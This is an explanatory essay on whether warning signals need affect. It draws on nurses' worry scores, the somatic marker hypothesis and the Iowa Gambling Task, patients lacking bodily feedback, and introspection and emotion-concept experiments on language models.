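# Can Systems Without Affect Develop Reliable Signals That Something Is Wrong?

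## What counts as affect, and what counts as a reliable warning signal?

Affect is the psychological term for states such as fear, relief or unease. These states have valence, meaning they are good or bad for whoever is in them, and arousal, meaning a level of activation in the body or brain. People often become uneasy before they can say what is wrong. According to the somatic marker hypothesis, an influential theory, these early warnings come largely from emotional signals from the body. Engineers build systems that flag abnormal inputs and estimate their own chance of being wrong, usually without trying to give those systems emotions. Does a system need affect, or something that works like it, to notice reliably that something is wrong?

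Many hospital nurses describe knowing that a patient is about to get worse. *When Nurses Worry*, an analysis of research on this kind of intuition, cites accounts of a "sixth sense" that a mere look in the patient's eyes can trigger. For *The fifth vital sign?* (2019), Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues had nurses on four hospital units score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift and whenever it changed. Across 31,159 patient-shifts, these scores predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours more accurately than most published early-warning scores, which hospitals calculate from vital signs and other records. The study could not determine how much of this accuracy came from intuition and how much from deliberate analysis.

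The machine case comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity that a word evokes in a language model, then added that pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought". In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 first denied detecting one, then described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", said "wait, that's odd", and correctly named amphitheaters as the injected concept. Lindsey counts that trial as a failure because the model could have noticed the injection by reading its own words. A trial counts as a success only if the model reports the injection before mentioning the concept. Opus 4.1 met this standard about 20% of the time, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

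Nobody measured affect in either case. The nurses filled in a form with "worry" in its title, and Lindsey collected sentences from a model trained on human writing, which often describes people finding things odd.

### Four things called affect

Researchers have no agreed definition of emotion; *Towards a comparative science of emotion* cites one count of 92 definitions. Most who study humans accept some version of a componential view, in which an emotion is a loosely coordinated change in feeling, thought, readiness to act, expression and physiology. Because the coordination is loose, some components may occur without others, so two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it has affect. Four uses of the word "affect" cause most of the confusion.

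Affect can mean a bodily reaction, such as a faster heartbeat or sweating palms. The neurologist Antonio Damasio, who proposed the somatic marker hypothesis, reserves "emotion" for roughly this. *SEAI*, which describes an AI design based on Damasio's theory, explains that the bodily change can happen unconsciously, and a feeling arises only when the organism senses its consequences. The organism can sense them through the actual body (the "body loop") or through the brain's simulation of it (the "as-if body loop"). So even the bodily account allows for a marker without a new bodily change.

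Affect can also mean the conscious feeling itself, such as what it is like to be afraid. *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious* discusses Damasio's later view that feelings are "at once mental and physical" and depend on continuous interaction between the nervous system and the internal organs. If that is right, a system with no organs has no feelings, however well it performs.

Biologists who compare species often use "affect" to mean a valenced state that redirects the whole system, whether or not the animal feels it. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* uses the word this way and keeps "feelings" for conscious experience. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, describes the structure as "fan-in/fan-out": many kinds of evidence of danger feed into one central state, which then changes breathing, heart rate and movement together. This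 is a control system for situations where a reflex is too rigid and deliberation too slow. A crayfish's escape circuit does not qualify, because a narrow trigger sets off one all-or-none movement. The definition does not specify a biological body, and Adolphs remarks that an engineer would build the same features into an artificial system that had to do the same job.

Finally, a system can represent an emotion concept. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 different emotions and extracted a characteristic activation pattern for each. The "afraid" pattern responds when a user describes a break-in, much as a reader understands fear in a story without being frightened. The patterns also influence behaviour. Adding the "hostile" pattern while the model considered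 an activity made it less likely to choose that activity, and adding the "blissful" pattern made it more likely. Sofroniew and colleagues call this influence "functional emotions" but stress that it does not imply experience. They found no sign of an emotional state that persists in the model's activity.

That influence makes emotion concepts somewhat more like valenced states, though it is unclear how much. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) points out that an internal state which shifts choices might be closer to a desire or preference than to a valenced state, and that having beliefs about one's own valenced states is different from having such states. A model's beliefs about its own valenced states could therefore all be false.

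Defenders of the somatic marker hypothesis usually use "affect" to mean a bodily reaction or a simulation of one. People who deny that machines have affect usually mean conscious feeling, and some add that feeling needs a body. People who think a machine could have something like affect usually mean a valenced state, though the laboratory evidence from language models mostly concerns emotion concepts. These positions also need different evidence. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), interventions and their downstream effects can establish a state's causal role, while claims about experience rest on first-person reports or on indicators that presuppose a theory of consciousness.

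### What the signal is about

A system can be good at one kind of warning and useless at another. An error is an output that fails some standard, like a wrong answer or a mistyped letter. An input or internal state is novel when it differs from what the system has come to expect. Uncertainty is about how likely an output is to be wrong, before anyone has checked it. Deception is an attempt to make someone else believe something false.

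These do not always occur together. A system can answer a novel question correctly and be confidently wrong about a familiar one. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes work showing that language models state falsehoods with high certainty across many models and tasks. An uncertainty signal would not detect those errors. A competent liar is neither mistaken nor unsure, so there is no reason to expect an error signal or an uncertainty signal to respond to a lie. The amphitheaters trial was about novelty, since the injected word made nothing false. The nurses were predicting what would happen to someone else, not monitoring themselves.

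### Detecting, reporting and acting

Typing experiments can separate a person's response to an error from their report of it. In *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, Pinet and Nozari (2022) asked volunteers to type dictated words against a deadline and to say after each word whether they had made an error, including any they had fixed. Among trials where typists had used the backspace key, they reported no error in 19% in one experiment and 10% in another with clearer questions. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the unreported corrections did not cluster in the middle of words, where memory for a sequence is weakest. *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing* summarises experiments by Logan and Crump in which typists took the blame for errors that the experimenters had inserted on the screen and denied real errors that the software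 had fixed. Their typing slowed only after the real errors.

Language models show a comparable gap. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced each "the" in a model's answer with an irrelevant word, such as "scarf", while the model was still writing. Surprisal, which measures how improbable the model's subsequent words were under its own predictions, rose in all 19 models. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies remarked on an odd word, and the model with the largest rise in surprisal did so in only 13% of its replies. Fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that one word had been substituted for another. Replies that addressed the oddity typically invented an innocent cause, such as a typo, a joke or a slip by the user.

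The rise in surprisal is weak evidence of detection, because garbled text is harder to continue and surprisal should go up whether or not anything in the model registers a problem. A warning signal here has to vary with whether something is wrong and be available to change what the system does. The swaps did change what the models did, but mostly by disrupting their replies. Between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word.

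Sometimes a model has the information but doesn't report it. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that denied any injection in its replies, even though its internal states carried clear traces of one, which faded in the final layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9% and increased false positives by 0.6%.

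Even a good report may not lead to action. When nurses' worry rose to the highest level during a shift, they called a doctor or other provider in 98% of cases, but the provider came to the bedside in 43%.

### Measuring reliability

For a system that raises an alarm on some of its outputs, the hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that do. Neither rate means much alone. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) ran the injection test on a version of the open model Gemma 3 27B that had not yet been trained from a text predictor into an assistant. This version answered "yes" in about 40% of trials with an injection, twice the hit rate of Opus 4.1, but also in 42% of trials without one, so it was detecting nothing. The assistant version had a hit rate of only 10.8% at one injection strength but no false alarms,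 which makes it the better detector.

Most signals come in degrees, so both rates depend on where someone sets the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on any one threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong case gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. The nurses' worry scores had an AUROC of 0.96 on the full five-point scale and 0.92 when the researchers merged the scale into three levels.

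AUROC measures only ranking, while calibration measures whether confidence matches accuracy, such as whether 80% of the answers a system gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) illustrates the difference with someone who states 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. This person has perfect discrimination but terrible calibration. A machine could use that signal by setting its threshold at 99.5%, but a person reading the numbers would be badly misled.

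A further complication is that a system which is good at a task has more evidence for judging its own answers, so a higher AUROC may reflect nothing but greater skill. The M-ratio corrects for this in two-choice tasks. Signal detection theory measures skill at the task as $d'$, the distance in standard deviations between the evidence that the two kinds of stimulus produce. Meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need in order to generate the confidence ratings that the researchers actually observed. Then

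$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

A value of 1 means that confidence reflected all the information available for the decision. A value below 1 means that some of that information was lost, and a value above 1 means that confidence reflected additional information, such as evidence that arrived after the answer.

Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5 and two other language models on three such tasks, and every M-ratio fell between 0.5 and 1. On one task, detecting whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence, GPT-5's $d'$ was more than double that of the others, but its lead in M-ratio was too small to settle whether the difference mattered in practice. The M-ratio does not measure how far to trust an alarm, because a system that can barely do the task might have an M-ratio of 1 and still give nearly worthless warnings.

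How far to trust an alarm also depends on how common failures are. Let $b$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $h$ the hit rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The chance that an alarm is true is

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{hb}{hb + f(1-b)}$$

Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong, and an alarm goes off on 90% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, it goes off on 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 990 of the 9,900 correct ones, so about 8% of its 1,080 alarms are true. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise this to about 48%, while catching every wrong output would raise it only to about 9%. The original alarm is still useful, because about 0.1% of the outputs that don't trigger it are wrong, compared with 1% of all outputs.

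The nurses faced even rarer events, with a baseline risk of transfer to intensive care of 0.15% per patient-day. At the highest level of worry the risk was 5.8%, a 38-fold increase, though most of these patients were still not transferred. Reviewers judged that 77% of the 492 episodes the nurses had flagged as possible deterioration were real. Most of the difference arises because many patients deteriorate and recover on the ward, so they count as real deteriorations but not as transfers. The review covered only flagged episodes, so it gives little indication of how many the nurses missed.

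### Necessary, useful or sufficient

If affect is necessary for reliable warning, no system can warn reliably without it. If it is sufficient, any system that has it will warn reliably. If it is only useful, a system warns better with it than without it. People easily confuse these claims, and the evidence for each is different.

Adolphs explains that neuroscientists typically test whether a circuit is necessary for a behaviour by damaging it and seeing whether the behaviour disappears, and whether it is sufficient by stimulating it and seeing whether the behaviour follows. Both inferences need extra assumptions; stimulation, for instance, works only if the rest of the system is intact. Drawing conclusions about machines requires an even bigger assumption. If people lose their warnings along with their bodily signals, that shows how human brains produce warnings, but a system with a different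 design might produce them another way. One reliable system without affect would refute the general claim that reliable warnings require affect.

Whether a system without affect exists depends on what "affect" means. If it means bodily responses such as sweating palms, a language model on a server plainly has none, so the claim that reliable warning signals require affect can be tested fairly directly. If it means conscious feeling, there is no agreed test for whether a system has it. If it means valenced states, a defender of the claim can reply that any alarm able to redirect the whole system is already affect, which makes the claim close to true by definition.

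Judging whether a warning signal is useful requires a comparison, and hit rates alone are not enough, because an anxious monitor may catch more problems simply by raising more alarms of every kind. A monitor that discriminates better must have more hits at the same false-alarm rate, or a higher AUROC.

Sufficiency is the easiest of the three to doubt. Many people feel dread on flights that land safely. Similarly, when a user's description of a break-in activates the "afraid" pattern in Claude, the activation doesn't indicate whether Claude's answer is wrong.

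## Do bodily emotional signals steer people away from bad choices?

Much of the case that people need emotion to avoid bad choices began with one patient, whom neurologists called EVR and later "Elliot". He was a successful accountant until, at 35, he had surgery for a brain tumour. The surgeons removed the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, on both sides of his brain. In *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, Colombetti (2008) recounts that Elliot then ignored his relatives' warnings, put all his money into a partnership with a man of doubtful reputation, and went bankrupt. He also lost one job after another and divorced twice. Yet he did well on tests of intelligence and memory, and he gave sensible answers to interviewers' questions about social and moral problems.

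Damasio saw other patients with similar damage and similar lives. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) reports that their knowledge, language, attention and working memory were intact, but that they showed and felt little emotion in situations that would once have moved them. Damasio concluded that the missing emotion probably helped to explain their bad decisions.

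### How a marker is supposed to work

Suppose a woman once lost her savings to a charming business partner and felt sick about it. On Damasio's account, her ventromedial cortex stored a link between that kind of deal and that bodily state. The link can bring the feeling back, but it doesn't contain the feeling or the facts of the deal. Years later, another charming man proposes a deal. As she recalls relevant facts and pictures how things might turn out, her ventromedial cortex sets off the old emotional response through structures such as the amygdala. This response can change her heart rate, sweating and hormone levels, and her brain's map of her body then takes on something like the old pattern (the body loop). Her brain can also produce a similar pattern while bypassing the body (the as-if loop). Damasio believes the body loop is the original mechanism but that people may now use it less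 often than the as-if loop.

The revived pattern occurs alongside the imagined outcome and marks it as bad. It works as an alarm if she notices it, and it can still bias her against the deal if she doesn't, for instance by changing the release of brain chemicals such as dopamine. Either way, she can drop the deal quickly and reason about the remaining options. Without markers, all the options look about equally good, and she has to reason through every combination of option and outcome. Damasio expects this to be slow and error-prone, and he treats random or impulsive choice as a related result.

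Slowness and impulsiveness are different problems, and Colombetti argues that Damasio treats two hypotheses as one. In the general hypothesis, which she calls SMH-G, markers are bodily preferences that people need to choose at all. Someone without them should struggle to decide, as Elliot did when he spent hours choosing where to eat. In the specific hypothesis, SMH-S, markers make people take long-term consequences into account, so someone without them should choose readily but short-sightedly, as Elliot did with his business partner.

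Linquist and Bartol, in *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, count at least 38 versions of the somatic marker hypothesis. Some make markers necessary for decisions and others make them merely helpful. The versions also differ on the stage of a decision at which markers act. One version is about noticing that something is wrong. A child who was scolded for chasing a ball into the road may feel a jolt the next time her ball rolls away, which interrupts the game and makes her think about traffic. The marker only makes her realise that she has a decision to make, and doesn't help her weigh the options. Linquist and Bartol think that Damasio's evidence fits this role, or a role in motivating people to act on their decisions, better than it fits a role in evaluating options. Damasio and a colleague briefly suggested something similar in 1985, but the experiment that made the hypothesis famous tests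 how people choose between options already in front of them.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's group first looked for missing markers by measuring skin conductance responses, the brief rises in sweating that indicate arousal. Patients with ventromedial damage responded normally to loud noises and deep breaths. Unlike healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, they didn't respond to pictures of mutilated bodies or social catastrophes. This fits the idea that they had lost the link between complex situations and bodily states, although looking at pictures involves no decision.

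The group therefore designed a card game, now called the Iowa Gambling Task. Players get a $2,000 loan of play money and try to make as much profit as possible by turning over cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. The game ends after 100 cards, but players don't know this in advance. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty.

| Deck | Gain on every card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
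|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B lose money in the long run, but they look better at first because they pay twice as much per card and the big penalties come later. In the original experiment, 44 healthy people sampled all four decks, gradually moved to C and D, and finished ahead. Six patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing mainly from A and B until they lost the whole loan and had to borrow more.

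Damasio's group reversed the game to test whether the patients were too fond of rewards or too indifferent to penalties. Every card now carried a loss and the gains came unpredictably, but the patients still chose badly. The group concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences of any kind. This would support the specific hypothesis, but Colombetti points out that the game doesn't require foresight, since each card's penalty comes with the card. Someone who cared only about the next card, and used past cards to predict it, would probably start with A and B and then abandon them as the losses mounted, just as healthy players do.

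The game doesn't support the general hypothesis either. The patients had no trouble choosing and chose consistently. Colombetti adds that patients with damage to the amygdala, who lack skin responses even to wins and losses, also make choices in the game, though bad ones. The general hypothesis is hard to refute, because markers can be almost any change in the body, or a simulation of one. For example, some patients who have lost much of their bodily feedback play the game normally, but a defender can always suggest that other bodily signals or the as-if loop guided them.

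The main evidence for a warning signal came from skin conductance, which the researchers recorded during play. Healthy players began to show strong responses in the few seconds before choosing from a bad deck, and these responses grew as the game went on. The patients showed none of these anticipatory responses, although they did respond after losing money.

*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1997) then made the bolder claim that players were already producing anticipatory responses, and starting to favour the good decks, before they had even a hunch about which decks were risky. The experimenters stopped the game after 20 cards, and again after every ten, to ask players to tell them "all you know about what is going on" and how they felt about the game. On average, players expressed a hunch at around card 50 and could explain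 it at around card 80. Some healthy players never worked out the game but still produced the responses and chose well. Several patients did work it out, yet they produced no responses and went on choosing badly. If all this is right, a bodily signal was guiding people before they knew anything was wrong, and knowledge without the signal was not enough for them to choose well.

### What the players knew

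Open-ended questions are a poor way to find out what someone knows, because people leave out things they aren't sure of and some say less than others. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, had 20 students play the game with the original questions and another 20 with much more specific ones. The second group rated each deck, estimated what it would pay on average, and said which deck they would choose if they had to stick with one. They also estimated each deck's usual win, its average loss and how often it produced a loss, which let Maia and McClelland calculate a second estimate of its value.

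They distinguished three levels of knowledge. At level 0, a player has no conscious preference for a good deck. At level 1, the player prefers a good deck but can't report anything about payoffs that would justify the preference, and at level 2 the player can. They also redefined a good choice. Because decks A and B pay more at first, they counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had given that player the best average results so far.

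Maia and McClelland reproduced the statistically significant findings from 1997 when they used the original questions. With the specific questions, they found that players who chose well almost always had level 2 knowledge. Only two players ever chose well and preferred a good deck without being able to support the preference with numbers. One was choosing more or less at random for most of the game, and the other could explain her preference in words. Most players showed knowledge of the best decks at the first set of questions, after 20 cards, and they reported that knowledge more reliably than they acted on it. Asking more questions didn't significantly change how well people played.

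Damasio had reported that even players with excellent memories, thinking aloud as they played, couldn't calculate each deck's net gain or loss, and he inferred that players must "sense" which decks are risky. But to choose well, a player only needs a rough idea of which decks are better, and the students had that. Maia and McClelland also note that the 1997 evidence that players chose well before they had any hunch was not statistically significant.

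They did not record skin responses in their experiment, so they could not compare when knowledge and bodily signals appeared in the same people. They also acknowledge that a player might have the relevant knowledge without using it to choose. Still, their results show that healthy players' choices can be explained without an unconscious signal.

In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reply that this objection misses the point. The hypothesis requires an emotional signal, conscious or not, and is compatible with players knowing any amount about the decks. They point to patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway, and ask why these patients had no skin responses if knowledge produces them. They see the students in Maia and McClelland's study, who knew more than their choices reflected, as further evidence that knowledge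 doesn't guarantee good decisions.

Maia and McClelland (2005) have a simpler explanation for the students' choices. Someone who is still unsure about four decks ought to try the apparently worse ones occasionally to learn more about them. They also found that, on every measure, at least 80% of their own students knew by card 50 that C and D were the good decks. Since the 1997 study contains no statistically significant evidence that skin responses distinguished the decks before about that point, knowing which decks were good could have caused the responses.

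This exchange may not settle the question, but I think the claim that the body reacts to bad choices before people consciously know they are bad has lost most of its support. The patients' failure to act on what they know still needs explaining.

### Why the patients keep choosing the bad decks

Patients with ventromedial damage may have a narrower problem: they struggle to stop doing something that was once rewarded. Psychologists test this with reversal learning. In an early experiment that Maia and McClelland describe, patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes learned to touch one pattern on a screen and leave another alone. When the experimenters reversed the rule, the patients could say that it had changed, but they didn't change their behaviour to match. The Iowa game contains the same kind of reversal, since decks A and B start out as the best and then turn bad.

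Fellows and Farah (2005) tested this explanation in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage* by rearranging the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. The patients then played about as well as healthy people. Fellows and Farah conclude that difficulty with reversals largely explains why these patients do badly on the original game. Patients with damage higher up and further to the side of the frontal lobes also did badly, but apparently not because of difficulty with reversals. Failing the game therefore does not specifically indicate that someone has lost their markers.

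Bechara and colleagues answer that reversal learning needs an emotional signal, because something has to prompt a person to stop. They add that the patients leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy players do, but return to it sooner and more often. Computational modeling of the patients' choices suggested that the latest outcome influenced them more than the whole series of earlier outcomes.

The brain has a more direct way to produce a stop signal than through the body. Maia and McClelland explain that the ventromedial cortex connects both to brain areas that control the body and to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps select actions. Damage to the parts of the striatum that receive these connections also impairs reversal learning. A signal sent from the cortex to the body and back would be slower and noisier than one sent straight to the striatum. Ventromedial injuries typically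 affect several of nearly a dozen distinct areas, so a patient could lose both anticipatory sweating and reversal learning even if neither depends on the other.

The patients chose well in the rearranged game even though they lacked markers there too, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people generally need markers to choose well under uncertainty. Markers may still help people abandon something that has stopped working, which is close to the purpose of a warning signal. But the evidence for this is that the same injury removes both the ability to produce markers and the ability to abandon a failing choice, and nobody in this dispute had separated the two in people.

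### What the skin response predicts

Even in healthy players, it is unclear what the skin response indicates. The bad decks, A and B, also involve the largest sums. Colombetti describes an experiment in which Tomb and colleagues separated these two factors by giving the good decks the larger sums. Ten cards from a good deck paid $2,250 and cost $1,500, while ten from a bad deck paid $250 and cost $1,000. Players now showed larger skin responses before choosing from the good decks. The obvious explanation is that people sweat when a lot of money is at stake.

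Damasio's group suggested instead that the responses in this version reflected a positive marker that attracted people to the good decks. That could be true, but then the skin response alone can't indicate whether to choose a deck or avoid it, because it measures arousal and not valence. Maia and McClelland observe that the group had not identified any other bodily measure that could distinguish positive markers from negative ones.

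*Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 20 studies that measured bodily responses in a total of 1,364 healthy players. Across the 15 studies with usable data, players with larger anticipatory skin responses did better at the game, but the correlation (r = .22) accounts for only about 5% of the differences in performance. In eight studies that compared the decks, responses were only slightly larger before choices from bad decks (r = .10).

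An effect of r = .10 would make a weak alarm. If it described single choices, with equal numbers from good and bad decks and normally distributed responses, it would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.56, barely better than guessing. A single response probably separates the decks even less well, because most of the studies compared averages over many choices, and averaging reduces noise. The true effects may also be smaller than the published ones. Simonovic and colleagues consider publication bias likely, meaning that studies that found no effect were less likely to be published. None of the 20 studies reported calculating in advance how many participants it needed.

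Experiments designed to settle the question of timing have not supported the hypothesis. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, recorded players' skin conductance and also asked the same players every ten cards what they knew about the game, which Maia and McClelland had not done. The players did well, and most had partial knowledge of the game, which typically began to emerge around card 20. Their anticipatory skin responses didn't differ between good and bad decks, either before or after they could say which decks were which.

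In *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, Wright and Rakow (2023) used a different choice task, in which the chances of winning and losing changed as people played. Several different tests of the skin data failed to support the hypothesis, even though a quick emotional signal might seem especially useful in such a task. Wright and Rakow do not conclude that the hypothesis is false, since a failed prediction could also result from problems with the task or the measurements.

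Some of the confusion may come from how researchers analyze the data. They usually average each player's skin responses over the whole game and compare players with one another, but the hypothesis is about what happens within a person from one choice to the next. People who sweat more overall might do better simply because they are more attentive, in which case the correlation of .22 would not reflect markers at all.

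Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025) separated the two questions in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*. They took data on 4,900 choices by 49 people who had played the standard game in an earlier experiment, and compared each skin response with that person's own average. When a response was one standard deviation larger than usual, the odds that the person would then choose a *risky* deck were 14% higher (95% confidence interval 1% to 28%). People with larger responses overall were slightly less likely to choose risky decks, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

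The 14% estimate applies only to the start of the game, because the model allows the effect to change with each card. At that point, it would raise a typical player's chance of choosing a risky deck from about 55% to about 58%. The effect was clear only for about the first 30 cards. In the model, larger responses go with slightly fewer risky choices by the end of the game, but the change in the effect was not statistically significant (p = .07).

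A bodily signal can track a risk without preventing it, so a stronger signal may come before a risky choice without causing it. A skydiver's heart races before she jumps because she has decided to jump. Her heart rate reliably predicts that she is about to do something dangerous, but it doesn't stop her. Similarly, a player who has already settled on a risky deck might sweat while reaching for it.

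In the original evidence, too, the strong responses healthy players showed before choosing from a bad deck did not stop them from choosing it, so if those responses were warnings, they failed. When a warning worked, a player would consider a bad deck, react, and then pick a good one, so the strong response would come before a safe choice. If that happened often enough, larger responses would go with fewer risky choices, but the 2025 analysis found the opposite early in the game.

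Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues are more optimistic. They suggest that the response begins as an unconscious sign of risk and starts to steer players towards the safe decks only once they have some idea of how the decks work. This fits the hypothesis, since a marker has to be learned before it can guide anyone. But the claim that the response steers players rests on the change that was not significant, and knowing something about the decks gives players another reason to choose the safe ones.

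To find out whether the bodily response prevents bad choices, researchers would have to change it and see whether the choices change too. Recording it more precisely can't answer that question.

### A learner with no body

Whatever the skin response does in people, nothing about the game requires it. A very simple program can learn to avoid the bad decks by keeping one number for each deck, $V$, its estimate of what the next card will pay. After each card it adjusts the estimate:

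$$V \leftarrow V + 0.1\,(r - V)$$

Here $r$ is the card's payout minus any penalty. The prediction error, $r - V$, is how much better or worse the result was than expected. The program moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the result.

Suppose the program starts with every estimate at zero and draws from deck B. The first card pays 100, so $V$ rises to 10. The second raises it to 19, because $10 + 0.1 \times (100 - 10) = 19$. After nine wins of 100, $V$ has reached about 61. The next card pays 100 but carries the penalty of 1,250, a net loss of 1,150, and

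$$V = 61.3 + 0.1\,(-1{,}150 - 61.3) \approx -60$$

One card has turned the program's favourite deck into one it will avoid. (Maia and McClelland describe the big loss as coming after nine wins, as here. The table of payoffs in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* puts it on the ninth card, in which case $V$ peaks at about 57 and falls to about −64.)

After the first ten cards of each of the other decks, the same calculation gives a $V$ of about −32 for deck A, 14 for deck C and 8 for deck D. If the program always takes the deck with the highest estimate, it leaves B after the big loss, spends at most five cards on A, and settles on C or D. It adapts to the reversal, which the patients fail to do, and it reaches a good deck well before card 50, when the average player in the 1997 study had a first hunch.

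If something made the program draw from B again after it had stopped, five more wins would bring the estimate back above zero, because each new card makes the old loss count for less. With a step larger than 0.1, the loss would lose weight even faster. The patients who left the bad decks after a loss but soon went back showed a similar pattern. Even their mistakes don't have to involve a missing emotion, since a learner that gives too much weight to recent results could make similar ones.

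The program has no body and no simulation of one, so bodily markers are not necessary for learning to avoid bad options in this game, and playing it well does not show that a person has them. The example can't tell us how people learn to avoid bad options. Human brains might use bodily signals to do what a single line of arithmetic can also do. Someone who thinks of affect as a valenced state might also say that a large negative prediction error is already such a state, or the beginnings of one.

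The game also makes the program's task easier by giving each card a positive or negative number, so the program never has to work out whether a result was good or bad. Outside the laboratory, there is no such score when, for example, a partnership is failing. Damasio thinks the body gives people a basic measure of how well things are going, through pain, pleasure and the regulation of bodily needs. He also proposed markers for situations with too many options and outcomes to reason through, whereas the program has only four decks to track.

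The program's warning also comes late. Its estimate for deck B was higher than ever just before the loss of 1,150. A learned somatic marker would have done no better on that card, since the deck had not yet produced a bad outcome to learn from.

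## What happens when the bodily or emotional signal is weakened or lost?

Sweating could correlate strongly with good choices without helping to produce them, just as a car's speedometer tracks its speed almost perfectly but disconnecting it doesn't slow the car. Weakening or removing the signal and seeing whether people do worse is a better test of whether they need it.

Studies of people who have lost a bodily or emotional signal can also mislead. If these people still do well, they may have kept part of the signal, or their brains may have compensated for its loss. Those who do badly may have lost something else along with the signal. The frontal-lobe patients' injuries, for example, impaired reversal learning as well as anticipatory sweating. People who lose feedback from their bodies but have intact frontal lobes provide a cleaner test.

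### Gambling without feedback from the body

North and O'Carroll (2001), in *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, gave the Iowa Gambling Task to 20 patients with complete spinal cord injuries at the sixth neck vertebra and to 20 healthy people of similar age, sex and education. An injury this high cuts off sensation from most of the body. It also separates the brain from the nerves that make the palms sweat, because those nerves leave the spinal cord lower down. North and O'Carroll expected the patients to take more risks, but the groups didn't differ significantly in the cards they chose or the money they ended up with.

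The patients might still have been slightly worse players. With 20 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. The injury also leaves some routes from the body to the brain open. North and O'Carroll point to hormones in the blood and to the vagus nerve, which connects the internal organs to the brain without passing through the spinal cord.

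In pure autonomic failure, by contrast, the nerves that control heart rate, blood pressure and sweating stop working, usually in middle age, so the body no longer produces most of the responses the brain would otherwise sense. *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004) reports that patients with the disorder were unimpaired on the gambling task. Only six were tested, but they chose the good decks more often than the healthy group did, so the small sample is unlikely to have hidden a serious impairment. They also scored normally on tests of recognising facial expressions and understanding other people's thoughts.

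People with these conditions may also feel emotions less intensely. *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution* summarises evidence that people with complete injuries high in the spinal cord report less anxiety and less intense emotions than healthy people. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) discusses an experiment in which people with complete spinal injuries recognised emotional faces normally but had difficulty judging their own emotional reactions to frightening and angry scenes. The patients with autonomic failure did worse than healthy people on only one test, which involved attributing emotions and may depend more on subjective feeling. If the spinal patients who played the card game also felt emotions less intensely, this didn't noticeably harm their choices.

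Some evidence suggests that bodily feedback matters. North and O'Carroll cite an early report that people with peripheral neuropathy, nerve damage that reduces feedback from the body, chose too many cards from the risky decks. But the impairment was mild, and the report appeared only as a conference abstract. In another experiment, people with epilepsy and implanted vagus nerve stimulators played the game twice, once with covert stimulation and once without. Their choices improved during the game with stimulation and got worse without it, but the two conditions did not differ overall.

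### The as-if body loop

Damasio can reply that the patients' brains could have simulated the missing reactions through the as-if loop, which doesn't depend on any surviving nerve. Someone who loses bodily feedback as an adult has decades of emotional experience to draw on. *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* suggests that the patients with autonomic failure may have behaved normally because they became ill late in life, when their responses to social and emotional situations were already established.

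This explanation works better for social habits than for the card game. The decks were new to the patients, so they could not have known from earlier learning which ones to avoid. Their brains would have had to simulate an unpleasant bodily state after a loss, link it to the deck, and revive it before the next choice. That is possible, but then the body itself would have contributed only the original patterns, years earlier.

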